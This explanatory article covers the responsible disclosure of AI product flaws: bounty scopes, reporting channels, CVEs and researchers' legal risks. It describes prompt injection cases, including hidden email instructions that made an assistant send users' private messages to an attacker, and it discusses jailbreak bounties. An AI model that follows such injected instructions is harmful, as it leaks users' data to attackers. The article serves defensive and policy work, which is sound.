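# Responsible disclosure of flaws in AI products by independent researchers, and why reports are dismissed or removed

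## What counts as a flaw in an AI product, and what is responsible disclosure?

Responsible disclosure means telling a product's maker privately about a flaw, giving the maker time to fix it, and only then telling the public. The practice comes from software security and now extends to AI products such as chatbots, coding assistants, email programs with a built-in language model, and the models that companies rent out to other developers. Many of these flaws are found by independent researchers, who test a product without being employed or commissioned by its maker.

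Researchers and vendors mostly agree on what counts as a flaw in ordinary software, but argue about when to publish it. With AI products, they are again debating what counts as a flaw, because a chatbot can cause harm even when all its code works as written.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

The usual word for a flaw in software security is "vulnerability". *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerability reports.

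*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve systems for reporting AI problems and provides a common form for them. It defines a "flaw" almost as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, except that the violated policy may concern safety, security or any other undesirable effect of using the system. A model that gives dangerous medical advice therefore has a flaw, even if nobody has broken into the system.

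An incident, in the same scheme, is a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The scheme defines "vulnerability" in exactly the same words as "hazard", because safety engineers use one term and security professionals the other. For sorting reports, it is more useful to define a vulnerability narrowly, as a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the privacy of another user's data. A safety flaw is one whose harm lies in what the system says or does, whether or not a security property breaks. The form that Longpre and colleagues built makes much the same distinction with two questions, whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

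The word "implicit" leaves these definitions open to dispute. No maker has written down everything its product should never do, so a researcher and a company can disagree about whether an output reveals a flaw. Longpre and colleagues concede that any definition of a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior", and companies make these choices differently.

Some flaws found in AI products are ordinary software bugs. In *The Summer of Johann*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison lists one from August 2025 in a small Anthropic program that gives an AI model access to chosen folders on a computer. The program checked folder paths carelessly, which made it possible to get around that restriction. The fault was in the program rather than the model, and an engineer can correct a check like that in the code.

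Prompt injection is specific to AI. Text from a third party, such as a web page or an email, makes the system follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Willison described a case in early 2026 involving Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden instructions in one untrusted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form the attacker controlled. This counts as a vulnerability because private data left the account, even though the attacker didn't need a stolen password.

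A safety flaw may involve no attacker. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, cites bad mental health advice as an example of harm that general-purpose AI already causes. A chatbot can encourage a distressed person to do something dangerous without any data leaking or any account being taken over. A jailbreak falls between this case and the email theft, since it is the user who manipulates the model into producing what its maker has trained or set it to refuse.

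### The steps of a disclosure

CERT/CC divides disclosure into phases, which it adapted from ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard on how companies should handle vulnerabilities in their products. In the first phase, discovery, a researcher notices a problem and works out how to reproduce it. The researcher then reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. If the vendor does not answer, or several vendors share the problem, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take the report and pass it on.

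The vendor first decides whether the report is accurate and how urgent it is, a review called triage. CERT/CC treats these as two separate judgements, validation and prioritization. A vendor can therefore agree that a report is valid and still leave it in the queue behind reports of more serious flaws. The vendor then fixes the problem, usually with a software patch but sometimes with a workaround or a change of settings. Ideally, the person who reported the problem checks that the fix works.

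The next step is publication, when the vendor, the researcher and the coordinator may each release an advisory. The advisory often includes a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. The people who run the affected product then install the fix.

CERT/CC's list of phases doesn't include credit, but credit may be the only reward for a researcher who isn't paid. OpenAI commits to attribution "when relevant" in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), its policy for bugs it finds in other people's software. Google's plan in *Expanding Transparency* lets researchers stay anonymous, because many dislike having their name next to a sum of money. Under the plan, Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earned $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix.

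A main practical reason to publish a vulnerability is to get people to update, but this doesn't apply when a company runs the product on its own servers, as the makers of most chatbots do. The company can repair the fault there, and users have nothing to install. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that vulnerabilities of this sort reach the public less often. There are still other reasons to publish, such as letting users judge what risk they ran and letting other developers look for the same fault.

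### Coordinated and full disclosure

The process just described is coordinated disclosure. The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes the details to everyone without waiting for a fix. Supporters of full disclosure want to force vendors to move faster. Katie Moussouris argued the vendor's side in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). She wrote that most customers are protected only by an update, which needs testing because a failure rate of even 1% could affect millions of Microsoft's customers. She allowed for earlier publication if attacks had already begun, because many independent observers can confirm an attack in progress.

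CERT/CC, one of the oldest sources of these norms, has coordinated disclosures since it was founded in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, followed in 2014. It describes disclosure as a process through which vendors and finders "may work cooperatively" to reduce risk, and its goals include giving users enough information to judge the risk to their own systems. Neither CERT/CC nor the standard gave researchers much leverage over vendors that were slow to act.

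Deadlines gave researchers leverage over vendors. Google Project Zero is a team of Google employees who look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, most of it made by other companies. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors set the timing, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Evidence was also growing that attackers were finding the same bugs, so secrecy protected users less than it seemed to. The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days, with a short extension if a fix was nearly ready, and then published the vulnerability. By July 2025 it counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under the deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. These are the team's own figures, and they are much better evidence that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline than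 of how much the deadline improved matters, because the team describes the earlier decade only in general terms.

Ninety days became a common disclosure window, the time between a private report and publication. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Google Project Zero will shorten its window to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Vendors have objected to the change.

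Definitions differ on whether disclosure with a fixed deadline counts as coordinated. Project Zero's account uses "coordinated" for the older arrangement, in which the vendor decides the timing. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses the term more broadly and allows a reporter who cannot agree on a timeline with the vendor, or who hears nothing back, to publish when the originally proposed time runs out. The broader definition is more useful. Under it, a researcher who tells the maker first and announces a publication date has coordinated, even if the maker dislikes the date.

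### The trouble with "responsible"

"Responsible disclosure" is the older term, and many people in the field now avoid it. CERT/CC illustrates why with a dispute in which the vendor calls it irresponsible to publish without a patch, and the finder calls it irresponsible to leave the flaw open for so long. Each uses the word to defend their own interests, which doesn't settle what should happen next. The term also puts the researcher's conduct under scrutiny before anyone has looked at the vendor's.

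Microsoft dropped the term "responsible disclosure" in July 2010 in favour of "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". It noted that the drafters of the ISO standard had already removed "Responsible" from its title, and quoted the security researcher Chris Wysopal, who found the word "too loaded". Caudill (2015) writes in *Responsible Disclosure Is Wrong* that even the person who coined the phrase had come to prefer "coordinated". The old name is still used, and in everyday use both terms mean the same process.

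### Prompt injection in 2022

In spring 2022, Preamble, a small AI safety company, found that text fed to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could override a developer's instructions. The flaw, later named "prompt injection", had no ready fix.

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI about the flaw on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent further examples the next day and, by its own timeline, ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. The discovery and private reporting therefore followed standard practice, but this is one party's account, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI ranked the report or what it tried.

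Preamble wrote in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that prompt injection "did not have a quick, easy fix" in GPT-3, and the vulnerability was still there months later. A 90-day disclosure deadline counted from 3 May would have expired on 1 August. Preamble kept the technique private past that date, which hid it from attackers but also from the developers who were building products on GPT-3 that summer.

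Other people then found the flaw, including Riley Goodside, who posted examples on Twitter in which a line of inserted text made GPT-3 abandon a translation task. Willison (2022) wrote them up in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September. That same month, Twitter users took control of an automated GPT-3 account that posted about remote jobs. The episode is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. By the definitions above, a vulnerability had become an incident. Preamble published its correspondence on 22 September, 142 days after its first email, when the flaw was already public.

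In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a post for the security firm NCC Group, Jose Selvi (2022) credited Preamble's Jon Cefalu as the first to report the vulnerability to OpenAI and Goodside as the one who released it publicly. If Preamble had published nothing that September, the only evidence that it was first would have been emails that nobody outside the two companies had seen.

### Where AI strains the model

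Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor can reproduce the problem, repair it, and say when the repair is done. It also works best when there is one vendor. AI products make all of these conditions harder to meet, though some of the difficulties are familiar from software security.

A language model can give different answers to the same input. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, pointed out that this randomness in GPT-3 favoured the attacker, who could keep trying variations until one worked. It can also prevent a reviewer from reproducing a flaw that a researcher has reported. If a harmful answer appears in one run out of twenty, a reviewer who tries the input once has a 95% chance of missing it. Even after twenty independent runs, the chance of having seen it is only about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The reviewer may close the report in good faith, even though a product with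 a million such exchanges a day would give the harmful answer 50,000 times. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports on model outputs to state how often the bad output appears.

Besides dealing with randomness, the reviewer may be testing a different product without knowing it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people use through a website, a programming interface or another company's software. Developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a flaw, but most of the reporting forms surveyed have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

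A more fundamental problem is that prompt injection is hard to repair. An older attack, SQL injection, also slips commands into a place meant for data, and programmers prevent it by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one run of text, so the two can't be separated as cleanly. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". The Superhuman case came more than three years later. A vendor can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit what the product may do, for instance by stopping an email assistant from sending data to outside addresses. These measures can block a particular attack or make it rarer without removing the underlying weakness, so the vendor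 and the researcher may disagree about whether the flaw is fixed.

Conventional software has a milder version of this dispute. According to Help Net Security, Project Zero and a vendor often went back and forth several times before agreeing on a bug's status, especially for code that the vendor ran itself and did not ship to users. In response, the team stopped basing the publication date on the status of a fix.

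Similarities between models also complicate disclosure, because many flaws are transferable, meaning that an attack or a harmful behaviour found in one developer's system turns up in others. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the other affected companies uninformed, and publishing once that company has a fix exposes the rest. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so the researcher has to contact each one, through a different form each time. Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely.

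Software security has dealt before with flaws that affect many companies' products, such as Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in processor design. Google Project Zero lists them among its rare exceptions, allowing 216 days before public disclosure instead of the usual 90. With AI, it is harder to know whom to warn. Longpre and Appel note that companies build general-purpose models into their products, often without the public knowing. A researcher cannot warn a company without knowing that it uses the model.

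## Where can a flaw be reported, and which flaws are accepted?

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for a reporting channel at 264 companies that build AI products. They found none at 96 of them (36%), not even an email address for security problems. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Those companies usually accept reports of stolen data and hijacked accounts but usually reject reports of jailbreaks and false answers.

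### What 264 AI companies accept

The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Piao and colleagues chose companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, which cover nine kinds of AI product. They left out firms that had only added a chatbot to their website. For each company, they checked the contact file that websites can publish for security reports, the big bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd (which host programmes for many companies), and search engines. They then looked through the company's own site for anything they had missed. An outsider would probably search less thoroughly, so any channel the researchers missed is of little use for reporting flaws.

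Of the 264 companies, 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% had a disclosure programme without payment. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address. Ten of the bounties were private, so only invited researchers could see their scope.

Only 8% of the companies that make models had no channel for reporting flaws, against 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find such platforms harder to reach and attack than a public chatbot. Someone who finds a flaw in a famous chatbot will therefore nearly always have somewhere to report it, but the company may not accept that kind of flaw.

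The researchers counted how often the policies listed each type of flaw as in scope or out of scope. The table shows six of these types.

| Flaw named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
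| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a false answer stated as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the mentions of that flaw, not of all 264 companies. The 71% for prompt injection is ten of 14 mentions, and those ten companies are less than 4% of the 264. Jailbreaking has 11 mentions and hallucination only seven. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one mention in scope and six out of scope make 14%. With counts this small, one company changing its rules would move most of these figures by several points.

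The overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. When a policy described a flaw by the security goal it breaks, such as keeping one customer's data away from another, the company accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). Companies were much less consistent in accepting flaws when the policy named a technique or a kind of bad output. The same attack can fit both descriptions. For example, the hidden email instructions that made Superhuman's assistant send away private messages were both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to a user's mail. A researcher reporting a flaw like this has good reason to describe the unauthorised access first.

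### Three kinds of company

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles: 46 "proactive", 115 "silent" and 103 "restrictive".

The proactive companies have written policies on AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, ask for AI reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attack types to an existing list with little explanation. The last eight exclude AI flaws from their bounties but accept unpaid reports through channels such as a web form or a safety mailbox. OpenAI was in this group at the time of the study, but its rules have since changed.

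The silent companies have policies that don't mention AI, but this doesn't mean they refuse reports of AI flaws. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had nothing on AI flaws, yet Cursor had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. For 49 of the silent companies, the platform hosting their programme has added AI categories to its submission form, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" on a report to a company that has never announced whether it accepts such reports.

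"Restrictive" is a slightly unfair name for the remaining group. It contains the 96 companies with no reporting channel, many of which may just be young and disorganised, and only seven that explicitly refuse AI reports. Those seven include Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, though Nubank described its exclusion of products built on language models as temporary.

All of this describes written policy up to August 2025. The researchers couldn't see private bounties or internal testing, and they didn't submit test reports to find out what companies do in practice. At least twenty companies changed their AI rules in 2024 and more than fifteen did in the first eight months of 2025, so any of these rules may have changed since.

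### Why companies exclude some flaws

Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, the most common reason. Seven wrote that the supposed attack was the model behaving as expected. Five objected that such flaws can't be reproduced consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and two considered the flaw impossible to patch. Google rejected jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

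Google's point about the user's own session is reasonable in security, because a user who tricks a chatbot into being rude to them has attacked nobody. The argument is weaker when the model gives the user something dangerous to other people, such as help with a biological weapon, because the victims are outside the session. It also leaves out distressed users who receive dangerous advice without tricking the model.

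The claim that a flaw can't be fixed is harder to judge. Bug bounties pay for reports of faults that engineers can repair one at a time, and a tendency to produce harmful text isn't that sort of fault. Piao and colleagues give the companies' side of the argument, which is that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter. The comparison is too generous to chatbots, because a spell-checker doesn't write the letter. Piao and colleagues also conclude that these companies are shipping products which, by their own account, they can never fix, or at least not directly.

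The exclusions matter because they cover many of the harms that reach the public. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors to 320 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of them. Only 5% of vendors treated such problems as in scope. The 41% may be too high, because the database relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover a shocking chatbot answer than a quietly repaired data leak, but the gap is still wide. The researchers recommend a dedicated way to receive reports of these problems and track trends, with enough data shared for outsiders to study the harm. They do not ask companies to pay for the reports.

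### The rules at four large developers

The large developers have more detailed rules than most, and those rules differ mainly on jailbreaks. The OpenAI entries below come from the company's own pages, chiefly its announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the Anthropic and Google entries come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by an outsider. The Microsoft entry is older, and the company's rules may have changed since August 2025.

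| Company | Where AI flaws go | What it accepts | Jailbreaks and harmful answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and safety bounties on Bugcrowd; separate form for harmful content | Security vulnerabilities, prompt injection by a third party, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information | Out of scope in general; private programme for biology | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Security reports through HackerOne; separate safety bounty by application or invitation | Security vulnerabilities; new jailbreaks that work across a set of harmful biology questions | Paid in the safety bounty, under a non-disclosure agreement | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*; Longpre and colleagues |
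| Google | AI bounty; separate channels for harmful content | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of user data, model theft, attacks from one account on another | No reward | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*; Longpre and colleagues |
| Microsoft | Bounty with its own severity ratings for AI flaws | Includes model theft and inputs crafted to cause highly unexpected output | No rule quoted in the study | Piao and colleagues |

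Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for the jailbreaks it considers most dangerous, but researchers must apply and show relevant experience to take part, according to the forum post. Google's AI bounty is open to the public but excludes jailbreaks. Its top AI reward in the post is $20,000, for the most serious kind of flaw in one of its most important products. A flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in a minor product such as NotebookLM.

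The post's author wants Google to reward jailbreaks that expose dangerous information. This would be hard to manage in practice, because millions of people can try to make a chatbot misbehave and somebody has to read their reports. Anthropic limits the number of reports by restricting who can take part, but it misses whatever an unknown researcher might have found.

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that publish their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI and conventional vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional vulnerability.

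### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

For years OpenAI's public bounty covered security only. An earlier version of its rules on Bugcrowd excluded "model issues" such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and requests for malicious code, unless they had a directly verifiable security impact on an OpenAI service. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and directed people to a feedback form that offered no payment.

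On 25 March 2026, OpenAI announced a second public programme, for flaws that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the reports together and can move a report from one programme to the other, so a report sent to the wrong programme should still reach the right team.

Much of the new programme concerns agents, meaning products that act for the user by browsing the web, running code or sending messages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the coding tool Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services among the products in scope. OpenAI accepts reports of attackers' text that hijacks an agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by an agent if the researcher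 can show "plausible and material harm".

Two further categories mostly protect OpenAI itself. One covers answers that reveal the company's proprietary information, including how its models reason. The other covers ways around its account controls, such as bans and checks against automated use. Both are legitimate concerns, but they have little to do with users harmed by a chatbot.

#### The 50% rule

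For hijacked agents, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible "at least 50% of the time". The announcement applies this threshold only to third-party prompt injection and the resulting data theft, although people sometimes repeat it as if it covered the whole programme. The general Bugcrowd rules, as quoted in the forum post, call for "consistently reproducible" issues, but allow less reliable attacks with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

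Requiring a minimum success rate for reported attacks makes triage simpler. A reviewer who can trigger the behaviour in a few tries can confirm the report and later check whether a fix has worked. Both checks take hundreds of runs when an attack succeeds only once in fifty attempts.

An attack can do harm even if it works less than 50% of the time. If a malicious email hijacks an assistant in one case out of ten, sending it to 10,000 of the assistant's users would compromise about 1,000 of them. If the attacker can send the same person seven such emails, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). The seven emails together would then meet the 50% threshold, although each one alone would fall far short. OpenAI's announcement doesn't make clear whether the threshold applies to a single message or the whole campaign.

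The forum post calls the rule "far too high of a burden" for this sort of reason, and I think the criticism is right about severity, though it leaves out the reviewer's problem. The rule is also unreliable near its threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of ten-run tests, so a researcher could have a qualifying flaw and fail to demonstrate it.

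#### Jailbreaks and the biology challenges

Jailbreaks remain outside OpenAI's safety programme. OpenAI gives the examples of a model using rude language or repeating information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make exceptions, case by case, for a flaw that opens a direct path to user harm and comes with "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

That second condition excludes more reports than it first appears to. Dangerous advice to a distressed user is a direct path to harm, but the remedy may be to retrain the model, which is hardly a discrete step, and an outsider can't inspect the model to propose anything more specific. Such a report could well have to go through the unpaid form, as it would have before the programme existed.

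OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks in private. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, meaning one prompt that would get it to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. A team that needed several prompts to get all ten answers could earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the exercise for a new model that September. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and also required the prompt to avoid triggering the product's moderation.

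In July, OpenAI (2026) turned these temporary challenges into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2025 agent challenge, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

There is a good case for secrecy here, because publishing a working prompt could help someone build a weapon. The agreement also means the public learns only what OpenAI chooses to release about how well its safeguards held. A researcher outside the programme who finds the same jailbreak can still report it, but there is no public bounty for doing so.

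OpenAI's rewards suggest its priorities. The safety programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps for reducing the risk, according to SecurityWeek. The top security reward rose to $172,000 with bonuses in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Some of that gap is to be expected, since a break-in at OpenAI could expose many users at once.

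According to the forum post, the safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities. The average payout over the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount on offer. The poster thought the most likely explanation was that the products were robust, but also considered low awareness of the programme and a reluctance to pay. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

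### Reporting to someone other than the maker

A researcher can also report a flaw to an organisation that accepts reports about any company's product. This helps when the maker doesn't respond or when several makers share the flaw, and it may also help when the faulty product runs on another company's model. Piao and colleagues want companies that build on someone else's model either to forward reports to its developer or to name the developer and direct researchers there.

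Four of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the developers' own channels existed, and even more didn't know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The shortest form, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, had seven fields, and the longest, run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had 53. Long forms are useful to the recipient, but they discourage people from reporting flaws. Only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's.

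These organisations do quite different things with a report:

- CERT/CC coordinates reports of vulnerabilities in any system and can publish the result. Its form has 13 required fields.
- CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has a form for security incidents, aimed at organisations that need help responding to one. Government systems and critical infrastructure are its main concern. The agency has other forms too, and this one suits a victim better than a researcher who has found a flaw nobody has yet used.
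- MITRE collects incidents for ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The aim is to learn how attackers work and how to stop them, and its form offers no route to publication.
- The AI Incident Database gathers harms that have appeared in the news. It is a good place to put an event on the public record, and a poor one for getting an unpublished flaw repaired.
- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, publishes failures and vulnerabilities that people submit. Longpre and colleagues found no process there for passing reports to affected companies.

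AVID does not coordinate between researchers and the companies affected, so a researcher who submits a flaw to this public database before telling the maker may unintentionally make a full disclosure. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty platform for AI flaws, does provide this coordination.

Eight of the twelve systems had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. A system could count even if it shared reports only with a government or the company whose product is at fault, and not with that company's competitors. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to let a researcher send one report to many recipients.

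Information about publication timing also gets lost, because only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about it. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a researcher has already published or is about to, since this affects which reports they handle first.

Some evidence shouldn't go through any of these channels. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending the output may be a crime, whatever the researcher's purpose. Google sends such cases to a separate process for illegal content. Of the twelve systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this kind of material.

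### Who assigns a CVE

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVE numbers, each only within its own scope. Many large software makers are the authorities for their own products, so they decide whether a flaw in one of those products counts as a vulnerability and gets an entry in the public list.

Letting the maker decide has advantages, because the maker usually understands the fault best and can tell when two researchers have found the same one. But an entry also shows customers a weakness in the product, so the maker has some reason to be strict about borderline cases. A researcher who disagrees can take the dispute to MITRE, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a "root" authority that handles disputes. The researcher can also publish without a number, though this makes the flaw harder for other people to track.

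Borderline cases are common with AI. Longpre and colleagues note that MITRE has recognised some CVEs for machine learning, but that the existing system has no precedent for many flaws specific to the field. When a product runs on the maker's servers, users often can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside can reproduce a flaw after the maker fixes it. If the maker declines to assign a CVE number and then quietly fixes the flaw, a third party asked to settle the dispute may have little left to test.

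A CVE identifies a vulnerability, so it does not suit most safety flaws. AVID and the AI Incident Database come closest to a public record of these flaws, but neither has the standing of a CVE among software maintainers.

### When the law requires a report

Most government rules on disclosure require organisations to have a channel for receiving reports. Longpre and colleagues list the EU's NIS 2 Directive, which covers critical infrastructure, and US rules for civilian agencies and federal IT contractors. Fewer rules require anyone to tell the authorities about a particular flaw or incident, and those that do apply to the company, not the researcher.

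The duty closest to this subject is in Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has applied since 11 September 2026. It gives the manufacturer of a digital product 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in it. An outsider's report can start the 24-hour period if it contains reliable evidence of a real attack. A researcher's demonstration on a test account doesn't qualify, because the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a malicious actor. Article 15 lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to the authorities. The Act covers products more clearly than services, so a chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside it.

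The EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules cover harm that has already happened. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to report serious incidents. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 55 already requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. An outsider can tell a company about an incident covered by either article, but a flaw that has hurt nobody will not normally qualify as a serious incident.

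Longpre and colleagues cite the US federal AI Action Plan of 2025 as a sign that governments are beginning to mandate incident reports, but the plan is a policy statement and doesn't bind companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also allows members of the public to report these incidents to the same office. The Act defines them narrowly, around catastrophic risk, stolen model weights and loss of control over a model, so an ordinary jailbreak or a leaked inbox would not count.

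## What legal risks does a researcher run, and what do safe harbors cover?

A company can accept reports of a flaw and still forbid the testing needed to find it. A researcher who does that testing may violate a computer-misuse law, the US ban on circumventing technical protections, or the company's terms of service. Ordinary chatbot testing mostly risks breaching the terms and losing the account, while the more serious charges depend on what the researcher accesses and how.

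A safe harbor is a company's promise not to ban or take legal action against a researcher who follows its stated good-faith rules. It can reduce the risk from that company, but it does not bind prosecutors or other companies.

### Access without permission

The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information, as quoted in *DOJ Announces It Will Not Charge CFAA Violations* (2022). A researcher can trigger it by getting into something they have no permission to enter. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a company that has suffered enough loss can sue.

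In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he used his authorized access to search a database for a forbidden purpose (The Federal Docket, *DOJ releases updated charging policy*, 2022). By the same reasoning, a researcher who asks a chatbot forbidden questions from an ordinary account hasn't gone beyond the access that account allows.

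A researcher's legal risk rises if their questions make the chatbot open another customer's files. It may also rise if the company has closed the researcher's account and told them to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly use a computer to gain unauthorised access to a program or data. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison. The Act has no public-interest defence for researchers, so they depend heavily on permission from whoever controls the system. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and share vulnerabilities. Depending on its wording, such a defence could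 still leave out tests for bias or harmful advice.

### The US Justice Department's good-faith policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must also design the work to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the class of product tested, or its users, safer or more secure.

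According to Marañon's *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases* (2022), prosecutors must also consult the Justice Department's computer crime specialists. *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), by the law firm Jones Day, says the department will not prosecute most cases in which someone only exceeded what a contract allowed.

The definition fits a researcher who makes an email assistant leak messages. It fits less well for a researcher testing whether a chatbot quotes higher rents to people with certain names, because discrimination of this kind isn't a security flaw. The definition mentions safety, but only in the part about how the researcher uses the results.

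HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, asked the department in April 2024 to cover tests for bias, toxic content and similar harms. In *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a filing to the White House science office, the company reported that the department had not done so. The department had meanwhile written to the Copyright Office in support of protecting AI bias research under a different law, so it evidently saw value in the work.

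In doubtful cases, such as testing after a ban, a researcher looking for bias can't count on the protection that the policy gives one looking for a data leak. This matters less for ordinary prompting, because a researcher who never accesses a system without permission doesn't need a policy that excuses unauthorised access. The policy also leaves state prosecutors free to use their own computer crime laws, and companies free to sue.

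### Circumventing technical protections

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so breaking the encryption on a program can violate section 1201 even if nobody pirates it. The ban is separate from the Act's rules on takedown notices.

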